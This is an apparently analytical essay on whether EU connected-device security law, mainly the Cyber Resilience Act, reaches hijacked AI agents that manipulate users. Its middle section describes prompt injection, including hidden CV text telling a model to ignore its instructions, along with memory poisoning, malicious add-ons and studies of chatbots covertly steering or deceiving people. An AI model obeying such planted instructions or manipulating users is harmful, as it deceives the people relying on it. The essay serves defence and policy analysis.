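# Applying connected-device security law to AI agents with social influence

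## Why connected-device security law raises a question about AI agents

Connected-device security law requires companies to protect products that link to a network, such as cameras, routers and toys, against intruders. The duties begin before the product goes on sale and usually continue for some time afterwards, because software needs repairs. The European Union has one set of rules for radio equipment and a much wider one, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which entered into force in December 2024 and applies in full from 11 December 2027. The United Kingdom passed its own Act in 2022. Lawmakers writing these rules had in mind devices that strangers could take over. Strangers can now also take over AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. People talk to these agents and act on what they hear. If a hijacked agent persuades its user to make a bad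 investment or not to see a doctor, has anyone broken device security law, and does anyone owe the user compensation?

### A market that does not reward security

A parent can compare two baby monitors on price and picture quality but not on how well they resist an attack, and the economic case for regulation starts with that gap. Chiara (2025) argues in *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* that sellers spend too little on security because buyers cannot see it and so do not reward it. Makers also have weak economic and legal incentives to repair flaws after the sale, and an attack on one product can spread through a supply chain to people who never bought it. EU lawmakers identified much the same problems in the first recital of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA): products have many vulnerabilities and inconsistent updates, and users lack the information to choose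 secure products or use them securely (EUR-Lex).

The Mirai botnet of 2016 fits this account closely. A botnet is a group of infected computers that someone controls without their owners' knowledge, and Mirai consisted mostly of cameras, routers and video recorders. The software used a crude method, scanning the internet for devices that accepted remote logins and trying ten username and password pairs on each, drawn from a list of 62. When a pair worked, the software sent the device's address to a server, and a second program logged in and installed the malware. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues counted nearly 65,000 infections in the first 20 hours and a peak of about 600,000. The operators used the devices to flood targets with traffic. On 21 October 2016, a Mirai attack hit Dyn, a company that directs web users to the right servers, and disrupted Amazon,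 Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The researchers thought the attacker was probably targeting gaming servers and that the disruption to other services was incidental.

Mirai was designed to hide on the devices it infected, so a camera's owner had little reason to notice or complain. The losses fell on Dyn, its customers and their users, who had no dealings with the camera's maker. Three men pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating and operating the original botnet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. One of them had posted the source code on a criminal forum three weeks before the attack on Dyn, and other criminals have used variants of it since. The convictions also did not fix the problem of default passwords. Antonakakis and colleagues recommended random passwords as a first step, along with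 automatic updates and security certification.

The weakness has persisted since Mirai. The parliamentarian Latombe's written question to the French government, *Faille de sécurité dans les babyphones vendus par de nombreuses marques*, cites a researcher's discovery that anyone with a browser could access more than a million connected cameras and baby monitors.

### The doll that strangers could speak through

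The cameras hijacked by Mirai did damage by sending traffic. In the same year, a toy raised a different concern, that a stranger could hijack a product and talk to its owner through it.

My Friend Cayla was a doll for children aged four and up, with a microphone and a speaker that connected by Bluetooth to an app on a phone or tablet. When a child asked a question, the app turned the speech into text and looked for an answer in its own database or on Wikipedia, and the doll read it out. The Norwegian Consumer Council, a state-funded body, had the doll tested and found that it accepted a connection from any phone in range, without requiring a code or a button press. An intruder could connect one phone to the doll, call that phone from another, and talk with the child. Cayla was marketed as "your new best friend", and the Council's *Letter of concern regarding user agreements and privacy policies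 for internet-connected toys* (2016) describes the poor security as a particularly serious breach of trust for that reason.

*Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016), by Bouvet, the consultancy the Council hired, reports how close a stranger had to be to connect to the doll. In the open, a phone that had never paired with the doll could connect from up to 13 metres, and one that had paired before could do so from up to 20. Through a double-glazed window the new phone had to be within about a metre, and from behind a concrete wall it could not find the doll at all. The realistic threat was therefore somebody already in the home or just outside it. The Council's headline figure of 15 metres, or "somewhat shorter" through concrete, overstated an intruder's range, although Bouvet used ordinary phones and stronger transmitters exist.

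Security researchers had demonstrated the flaw in early 2015, and the BBC had covered it. According to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016), the British distributor dismissed the demonstration as an isolated example, and the maker, Genesis, told the Wall Street Journal that it had fixed the problem. But the testers found the same open connection in November 2016, and Genesis had meanwhile launched a second version of the doll with the same defect. A pairing button would have fixed it. Norwegian toy chains still had Cayla in that year's Christmas catalogues, which is roughly what one would expect from Chiara's argument about markets where buyers cannot see the fault. Laughlin's *Safety alert*, for the British consumer group Which?, found that other Bluetooth and wi-fi toys from major retailers could also let a stranger talk to a child.

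The Council complained to Norway's data protection authority and consumer ombudsman. It also asked the Directorate for Civil Protection whether product safety rules could apply. The answer was uncertain because the EU's Toy Safety Directive, which covered Cayla, regulated physical, chemical, electrical and similar risks but not digital security.

Germany acted first, on a different ground. In February 2017 its network regulator banned the doll as a concealed surveillance device under section 90 of the Telecommunications Act. That section covers objects that pass for something else and are particularly suited to intercepting private speech or taking pictures undetected (Bundesnetzagentur, 2017). The legal test did not consider whether a stranger could speak to the child.

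The French data protection authority, CNIL, came closer to addressing how strangers could speak through the toy. It issued a formal notice to Genesis late in 2017, and CMS's *The over-connected doll, a Toy Story gone awry* (2018), a law firm's account, describes strangers using the speaker to communicate with the child as part of the case. CNIL had to treat the matter as a breach of privacy because its statute protected privacy. It later closed the file because, according to IAPP's *CNIL closes formal notice against IoT toy company*, the company had dealt with several of the issues and the toys no longer processed data within the scope of the French Act. That finding did not settle who could talk to the child.

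The affair did change EU law. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 29.10.2021 supplementing Directive 2014/53/EU* (2021) cites the Norwegian tests and notes that toy safety law had no requirements on privacy or fraud. The regulation activated duties for makers of connected radio equipment to protect networks, safeguard personal data and privacy, and protect against fraud. These duties have applied since 1 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*. IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on product conformity, reports that in February 2026 the Commission published a draft to repeal them from 11 December 2027, when the CRA takes over. The network duty addresses the problem Mirai exposed, and the privacy duty addresses the doll's ability to listen, but none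 of the three duties explicitly covers a stranger talking to a child through a device unless the stranger is after money.

### From the doll to the agent

Cayla matched keywords and recited encyclopaedia entries. Anyone who wanted to influence the child through the doll had to stand nearby and do the talking. With an AI agent, that person could be far away and the agent could do the talking.

The EU's AI Act does not define an agent (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*), but there is broad agreement on what sets one apart. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools or accounts, with little human approval in between. For example, when someone asks a shopping agent for a pushchair under £300, it searches several shops, reads the reviews, chooses a pushchair and pays from a stored card. Nannini and colleagues regard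 the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

Agents differ in their social influence, meaning their capacity to change what people believe or do because people talk to them, rely on them or follow them. The shopping assistant has enough influence to determine which pushchair someone buys. A companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, may have far more, since a person who confides in it every night may well care what it says about their sister or doctor.

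A compromised agent is one whose behaviour an outsider has altered against the wishes of those who supply and run it. For example, a present-day successor to the talking toy Cayla could run on a language model and remember earlier conversations. A stranger in another country could plant an instruction in that memory, and the toy would then start asking the child when the parents will be out, without any further action by the stranger.

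Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they could assess. If an agent runs a popular cook's social media account, and a hijacker has it post that a supplement cured her diabetes, the hijacker is manipulating her followers. A post that linked to a genuine trial and described it fairly would be persuasion, even if the hijacker was behind it. Some EU statutes define manipulation differently.

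Plenty of manipulation involves no hijacker. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Connected toys violate European consumer law* (2016) records that the doll Cayla came with built-in lines about how much she loved various Disney films, and that the app's maker had a commercial relationship with Disney. The product was working as its makers intended. A companion app that pleads with users not to cancel their subscriptions would be a current equivalent. An agent may also malfunction and invent a frightening diagnosis although nobody told it to. The user hears much the same words whether the cause is design, malfunction or attack, and rarely has the records to tell which. The cause matters a great deal in law, because security rules presuppose an intruder, and an app that manipulates on its maker's orders can be secure. The categories also overlap, since an attack often succeeds through a weakness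 that the maker could have removed.

### Who is involved, and what kind of law applies

Genesis made the Cayla doll, ToyQuest made its app, Nuance supplied the speech recognition, and Vivid distributed the doll in Britain and elsewhere. AI agents can also involve several companies. For an assistant on a furniture shop's website, the vendor is the company that supplies the assistant under its own name. Statutes variously call this company the manufacturer, producer or provider. If the vendor built the assistant on another company's AI model, that company is the model supplier. The shop is the deployer, because it puts the agent to use. The attacker is anyone who hides an instruction in a customer review to make the assistant recommend a bogus warranty.

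After such an attack, each business can blame another. The shop did not write the software, the vendor did not train the model, and the model supplier may never have heard of the shop. One company can also fill several roles, and with a companion app there may be no business between the vendor and the user. EU law already separates the duties of some of these roles. Nannini and colleagues observe that when an agent runs on a third party's model, regulators have two things to regulate, the model and the system, and that the system's provider and its deployer have different obligations.

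The law can reach these parties before sale or after harm. Rules before sale set conditions for entering the market, and a regulator can enforce them even if nobody has yet been harmed. The CRA takes this approach, borrowing the method of EU product safety law, in which legislators set essential requirements and manufacturers must show that their products meet them. Liability applies after harm, when a victim claims compensation and must prove a loss of a kind the law recognises. The German ban on the Cayla doll showed how little market rules do to help buyers get compensation. *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll* (Conradis, 2017) reports that parents were told to destroy the doll, and the European consumer organisation BEUC complained in *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla* (2017) that buyers would struggle to get any compensation.

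Security, which means keeping intruders out, also differs from safety, which means keeping people unharmed. Cayla could pass every mechanical and chemical test for toys and still let anyone with a phone connect to it. A companion app might have excellent defences against intruders but regularly reinforce a lonely user's delusions. The two do overlap in places. The CRA's first recital lists consumer safety and health among the things that cyberattacks damage, but stating that purpose is not the same as imposing a duty to prevent manipulation.

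### Three tests

Whether a law reaches a compromised agent that manipulates people depends on three tests:

1. Does the law cover the agent?
2. Does it treat the manipulation as a failure?
3. Who answers for it?

Cayla was a physical toy, so it was easy to tell that the law covered it. An AI agent may have no device of its own and run entirely on remote servers, so it is less clear whether laws that regulate products apply to it.

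A law that covers a device may not address the risk of strangers speaking through it. Toy safety law covered Cayla, but a stranger speaking through the doll would not have breached any of its requirements. Under section 90, a doll with a speaker but no microphone or camera could have stayed on sale even if strangers spoke through it. Intrusion is also harder to define for AI agents, because an agent that reads web pages and reviews takes in strangers' text as part of its normal work, so an attacker may not need to break in.

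Germany's ban on the Cayla doll stopped its sale but left parents to pursue their own refunds. If a hijacked AI agent persuaded a family to give away their savings, they would need much more than a refund. Because the attacker may be impossible to find, the family might have to seek compensation from the vendor, the model supplier or the deployer.

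## How an AI agent is hijacked and used to manipulate people

The Mirai malware took over cameras by guessing their passwords. An attacker can take over an AI agent in much the same way, by stealing the keys to its account or getting into the server behind it. An attacker can also hijack an agent without breaking in, by hiding instructions in a web page the agent will read, planting them in its memory, or putting them in an add-on that its user installs.

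### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, so that the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the attack works, the recruiter sees a good score and has no particular reason to doubt it.

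The candidate never touches the recruiter's system, because an attacker only has to place text somewhere the agent will look, such as an email, a document or a database record. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) and Liu and colleagues with introducing the idea. The survey cites two sets of tests in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models.

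The recruiter can hardly guard against invisible text. The vendor can limit what the agent may do after it reads text from a stranger, and the deployer can have a person check the result. A website that publishes customer reviews could also screen them for hidden instructions, although it may have no connection to the agent that reads them.

Text of this kind is already on the web, though it is rare and much of it is harmless. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instructions to AI systems on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. Some were meant to improve somebody's reputation, and others to disrupt AI systems or stop them from using the site's content. The intended targets included customer-support agents and hiring tools.

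Google's threat intelligence staff ran a similar search and found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Google explains that attacks are difficult to count because many apparent ones are articles about prompt injection. Even so, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. By August, criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

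### Why there is no complete patch

SQL injection, an older attack on websites, can be patched completely. The attacker types a database command into a search box, and the website passes it to its database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs the text as a command.

David C argues that language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from text they are only meant to read. A model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token.

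Developers can label untrusted text and train the model to give it less weight. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that labels and warnings do not create a hard security boundary. A filter that blocks known phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can always reword the attack. In research that Zorz (2026) describes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

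There is also a mathematical argument. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that turn all text into the same kind of numerical representation and have no enforced separation between instructions and data. The proof has three parts:

- Once text is in that shared form, the model cannot reliably work out where it came from.
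- The mechanism that relates each token to the others, called attention, lets untrusted text into the calculations that determine what the model does.
- Training covers a finite number of examples, but there are infinitely many ways to express the same instruction.

The proof does not rule out a different design that keeps instructions and data apart. It also does not show how often attacks will succeed, and a vendor can still make them rare. But a vendor who uses today's kind of model cannot honestly promise to have eliminated them. Google's security team takes a similar view. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

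David C therefore recommends limiting the damage. One rule of thumb is that a model reading something from a stranger should have no more powers than the vendor would give that stranger. For instance, an agent that reads incoming email should not be able to send money based on what it reads.

Restricting an agent after it reads untrusted content works better for actions than for conversation. A furniture shop can stop its assistant from issuing refunds after it has read customer reviews, but the assistant still has to talk to customers about furniture, and an attacker can use those conversations to recommend a bogus warranty. Separating instructions from data would not fully solve the problem either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can mislead an agent that obeys no outside instructions. Fifty fake reviews praising the warranty might have the same effect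 as one hidden command.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Many assistants now save facts and preferences between conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information or instructions in this memory, so one successful attack can affect the advice the agent gives weeks later.

The best-documented example comes from ordinary marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had found 50 different attempts to influence assistants' memories while examining 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. The attempts came from 31 companies in fields that included health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for adding the technique to a website was advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

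The companies used buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. The reader got the expected summary. If the attack worked, the assistant also gained a memory entry that it would treat as the reader's own preference.

A careful user could have spotted the request by inspecting the link, or found the entry later in the assistant's settings, but few people are likely to do either. The assistant's vendor was better placed to prevent this, since it decides whether text from a link can change the memory and whether the user has to approve the change. Microsoft has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and in several cases could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

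Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anybody received worse advice as a result. It gives an explicitly hypothetical example of a business owner who puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice. The technique can be used for more than marketing. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory.

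### Add-ons, accounts and servers

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that users can extend with add-ons called skills. A skill can give the agent new instructions and tools, and the agent acts on them with its user's logins. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that OpenClaw does not isolate a skill from the agent's authority, so once the user installs a skill, whoever wrote it gains complete control of the agent's identity without needing a conventional software exploit.

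Researchers found more than 230 malicious skills between 27 January and 1 February 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The skills were on OpenClaw's official registry, ClawHub, and on the code-sharing site GitHub. They had convincing documentation and looked like useful tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media accounts.

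Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender, which found that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks were malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, identified 49 of 2,556 skills (about 2%) as likely malicious. The two may have examined different skills and used different definitions, so neither figure is a safe estimate for the whole registry. The registry's operator could have checked skills before publishing them, and OpenClaw's developers could have restricted what a skill can reach. The user also had a choice, but the documentation was written to mislead them.

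Some attacks require no mistake by the user or the agent. Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's code contained a database key that any visitor could see. A visible key is normal for this type of database, but Moltbook had not set the access rules that make it safe. The founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

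The database held access tokens for 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages under its name. Readers would have had no sign that someone else was using the account. Wiz could also rewrite existing posts, and changed one to prove it. An attacker could have carried out a mass prompt injection by hiding instructions in posts that thousands of other agents would read. Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC, and the last of several fixes was in place by 01:00.

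Only Moltbook's operator could have prevented this, because the fault was not in the agents. Wiz reported that the data was exposed but did not report any misuse. Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, so the potential influence on people was smaller than the number of agents suggests. Of the four routes, this one most resembles the hijacked camera, and its fix was equally ordinary.

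### What a chatbot with hidden instructions can do to people

Researchers have tested the effect on people by writing the malicious instructions themselves and letting volunteers talk to the result.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of twelve chatbots, built by combining three models with four sets of instructions. Some chatbots were harmless. The rest asked for personal details either bluntly, after doing something useful for the user, or while offering sympathy and stories about other people. More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data, compared with 24% when the researchers instead showed people a form before the chat.

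The sympathetic chatbots collected less personal information than the other malicious ones, though still significantly more than the harmless ones. But people trusted them as much as the harmless ones and said they had lied just as rarely, while users of the blunter chatbots said so more often. An attacker who wants true answers and no complaints would therefore probably choose a sympathetic chatbot. People most often gave fairly mundane details, such as age, hobbies and country, but some disclosed their income or health conditions.

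Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to the case of a secretly steered shopping assistant. They asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and had a computer pick a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". The results depended heavily on what the chatbot's instructions were:

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
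|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an accuracy score, in which people who noticed no bias count as zero. The bottom row is the most relevant to a hijacked agent, since an attacker would normally want to stay hidden. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still did much better than simply listing the sponsored books first, and only 14.6% of participants noticed any bias. The choice of model made no significant difference. People were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly, which suggests that an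 agent can steer people without making false claims about the product.

The stakes were low, however. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of the book, about two-thirds took the dollar. People may be harder to steer when the stakes are higher, such as when they are choosing a pension.

Opinions are a tougher test of persuasion than books. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared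 with about 7p for a professional canvasser.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce, since the advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. This is consistent with *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment led by Hackenburg. According to the summary in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the main finding of that experiment was that factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size. An attacker may therefore be able to persuade a victim without using accurate claims or knowing much about them.

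Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading is somewhat reassuring about elections, but less so for someone who has already transferred their savings.

How much an AI changes people's opinions may also be a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the study found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

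Much of this may have been honest persuasion rather than manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested manipulation more directly, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of winning support for one side of a policy debate, an investment fund or a food supplement. In one version, they also instructed it to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

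In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. More manipulation did not reliably change more minds, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less success. Both versions of the AI did better than the cards on investment decisions, including whether people staked a small bonus. The health results were weaker, and on one measure the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards. A vendor that tests its model on financial advice therefore cannot assume the results apply to medical advice.

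### How much evidence connects hijacking to harm

None of these volunteers talked to a hijacked agent. The researchers controlled the system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor gives a model. An outsider usually has to insert instructions through a web page or a stored memory, where the model may ignore them. Safeguards can also hinder an attack. The models that Zhan and colleagues used refused to collect personal data until the researchers gave them a role such as detective. A successful hijacking would probably have similar effects, because the attacker's instructions reach the model as text, just as the researchers' did. But the experiments do not show how often an attack would succeed.

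The planted recommendations that Microsoft found are the closest example outside the laboratory of hijacking an AI agent to manipulate people. Companies tried to alter assistants so that they would influence their users, but there is no evidence of what any user then decided. The OpenClaw skills had a more obviously criminal purpose, stealing passwords, but the deception was in the attackers' documentation, so the agent did not have to persuade anyone. There is much stronger evidence that a hijacked agent could talk someone into a serious loss than that this has happened.

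A lack of confirmed victims would not be very reassuring, though, because people don't complain about manipulation they haven't noticed. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its purpose, about 85% of participants noticed nothing.

### How this differs from a hijacked camera

The Mirai botnet relied on default passwords, which an inspector can look for and a manufacturer can replace. Prompt injection instead exploits the agent's ability to act on ordinary language, which the agent needs to be useful. The attack may be a polite sentence in a product review, which makes it harder to say whether the agent has a "vulnerability" in the legal sense or whether the person who wrote the sentence has committed a crime.

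A hijacked agent keeps working, as the hijacked cameras did. But the cameras also sent floods of traffic that engineers could measure and trace. A poisoned assistant produces summaries and recommendations as before. It hasn't crashed and may not have leaked any data, so a customer who wants to prove that the product failed may have only its advice as evidence.

The harm also depends on the victim's own decision. A driver has no say in what happens after an attacker disables the car's brakes, but the user of a hijacked financial assistant considers its advice before making the transfer. The vendor can argue that the user was free to refuse, and the user may find it hard to prove that they would have refused without the manipulation. After Salvi and colleagues told their participants which books the chatbot had been promoting, most of those who had chosen to keep their book still wanted it.

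## Which AI agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

Whether the CRA covers an AI agent depends mostly on whether somebody supplies the agent as a product and on where its software runs. How much influence the agent has over people hardly matters. A compromised agent may reach its victim through a phone app, a kitchen speaker, a toy or a chat window on a shop's website, and the CRA covers only some of these.

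### What counts as a product

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements". Article 3(1) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) defines one as "a software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions". An app can therefore be a product by itself, without a device, and the product can include some of the work that remote computers do for the app.

Someone must also supply the product on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. Recital 15, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, also counts supplying software as commercial if the maker sells other services through it, or if it requires personal data for purposes beyond security, compatibility and interoperability. A free companion app that sells subscriptions would qualify, but an agent that a bank builds and supplies only to its own staff would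 not.

Finally, the product's intended or reasonably foreseeable use must include a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Under the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026), the sender must deliberately encode information and the receiver must be able to decode it. Unlike a doll that plays recorded phrases when squeezed, any agent that reads web pages or sends messages meets this condition.

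The draft treats a device and the software it needs as one product, even if the buyer downloads the software separately. One example is a fitness wearable with a phone app that displays its measurements. The Cayla doll could not answer questions without its app, so under the draft the two would probably be a single product today, even though different companies made them.

The CRA's main exclusions are products that already have their own security rules, such as medical devices, vehicles and certified aviation equipment, and products made exclusively for defence or national security. The medical exclusion matters most for agents with social influence. A therapy chatbot that legally counts as a medical device falls under the medical device rules instead, while a chatbot that its vendor offers only for companionship stays under the CRA.

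The CRA does not exclude AI. Under Recital 51, AI systems classed as "high-risk" by the EU's AI Act must meet the CRA's security requirements if they are also products with digital elements. The Commission has left the relationship between the two laws to possible later guidance, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

Dates also limit coverage. A product that was on the market before the main duties start in December 2027 is exempt from them until somebody substantially modifies it, as SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains. For software, the Commission counts from when the maker first offered that version, so a copy downloaded in 2028 may legally be a 2026 product. An update that let a companion app spend its user's money would plausibly be a substantial modification, because it would change what the app is for and add risks. Even then,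 only the modified part would have to comply, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. The duty to report attacks, however, has applied to older products too since 11 September 2026.

### The line the Commission drew in July 2026

Companies argued about how the CRA applied to cloud software for much of the time after its adoption. In July 2025, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE warned in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025) that manufacturers still did not know how much of this software the Act would cover. The Commission answered in its final guidance, published on 27 July 2026.

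According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, software counts as a product under the Cyber Resilience Act if the user obtains it and it operates on the user's side, but not if it runs remotely and the user merely accesses it. Downloaded phone apps and browser extensions are therefore covered. Web applications that people reach only through a browser are not covered unless they support the functionality of a covered product. The same applies to progressive web apps, which are websites that users can add to a phone's home screen, where they look much like ordinary apps.

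The CRA's articles do not state this line explicitly. They define software as computer code that forms part of an electronic information system, which fits code on a server as well as code on a phone. The European Commission's March draft even mentioned making software available "for download or remote access". The line also isn't purely technical, since an ordinary web page sends code that the visitor's browser runs on the visitor's device.

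Still, the Commission is probably correct that not all remote software is a product in its own right. If all of it were, lawmakers would have had little reason to write a special rule for the remote processing that belongs to a product. Recital 12 also excludes from the Act any website that does not support a product's functionality.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance as non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the CRA with authority. National regulators will probably follow the guidance until the Court rules, which may take years because most of the duties have not started. But a vendor that discovers an attack on its agent today has to decide within hours whether the agent is a product under the CRA and whether it must report the attack.

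### When the model runs in the cloud

The app on a user's phone is often little more than a window onto a language model that runs on a distant server. Whether the CRA treats that model as part of the product depends on three conditions in Article 3(2), all of which must hold:

1. The data processing happens at a distance.
2. Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions.
3. The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or someone else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

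SCHUTZWERK, a security firm, points out that the second condition covers any function, not only the main one. A manual alternative doesn't automatically exclude a function from the analysis either.

Suppose a vendor sells a companion app and runs its own model on a server. The model is part of the product because the vendor developed the software and the app cannot reply without it, so the vendor has to secure the app and the model together. Recital 11 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act describes a closely similar case, a phone app that depends on a database or programming interface from its own maker. The vendor still has this duty if it rents the servers from a cloud company, because the duty depends on who is responsible for the software.

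The Act covers the agent's memory for the same reason. Remembering earlier conversations is one of the app's functions, and the app could not do it without the vendor's storage software. An attacker who plants a false preference in that memory is therefore interfering with the product itself. The Act does not cover the web pages the agent reads, because the vendor took no part in developing them.

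The CRA also does not regulate the security of a manufacturer's whole network. Orrick reports that the Commission excludes internal systems such as staff records and the tools for building and testing software. By analogy, the CRA probably would not cover the computers that train a model, even though it covers the trained model. Orrick also lists the infrastructure for distributing security updates among the excluded systems, but SCHUTZWERK counts a manufacturer's own update service as part of the product.

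Many vendors have no model of their own and send each message to another company's model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The app is just as useless without the model, so the first two conditions hold. The third normally fails because the supplier developed the model for all of its customers, not under the vendor's responsibility. Recital 12 excludes cloud services "designed and developed outside the responsibility of a manufacturer".

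The nearest example to a rented language model in SCHUTZWERK's account is a generic storage service from another company. Such a service is not normally part of the product, but the manufacturer depends on it and must assess it with care proportionate to the risk. A rented language model fits this description legally, but the comparison is strained in practice because the model, unlike a storage service, determines what the product tells its user.

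A model supplier that also sells its own chat app has to secure the model as part of that app, but if a companion vendor uses the same model on the same servers, the model is not part of the vendor's product. The vendor's product still includes the layer the vendor builds around the model, such as the standing instructions, the memory and the code that controls which tools the model may use. Many of the practical defences against prompt injection belong in that layer, so part of the problem stays within the vendor's product even when the vendor rents the model.

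The text is least clear about arrangements between these two. For example, a vendor may pay a supplier to fine-tune a model (adapt it using the vendor's own examples) and host it on the supplier's servers. The vendor chose the examples but the supplier did nearly everything else, so it is arguable which of them is responsible for the software. The case for covering the model would be much stronger if the vendor had commissioned it from scratch. If the vendor instead downloads a freely available model and runs it as part of its own service, the model becomes a component of software for which the vendor is responsible, which is probably enough for the Act to cover it.

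It is also unclear whether a model is software. The Commission's draft interprets computer code as either machine code or source code. A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers set during training, which are not obviously either. This could matter to a company that sells only a file of weights, but it makes little difference to an app, which plainly contains code.

### Open-source agents

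People download agents such as OpenClaw and run them on their own computers, so these agents fall within the CRA's scope as the Commission interprets it. But most of the CRA will not apply to many of them, because nobody supplies them commercially.

The Act has special rules for free and open-source software. To qualify, software must have publicly available source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. According to Orrick, software does not qualify if the publisher shares the code only with paying customers.

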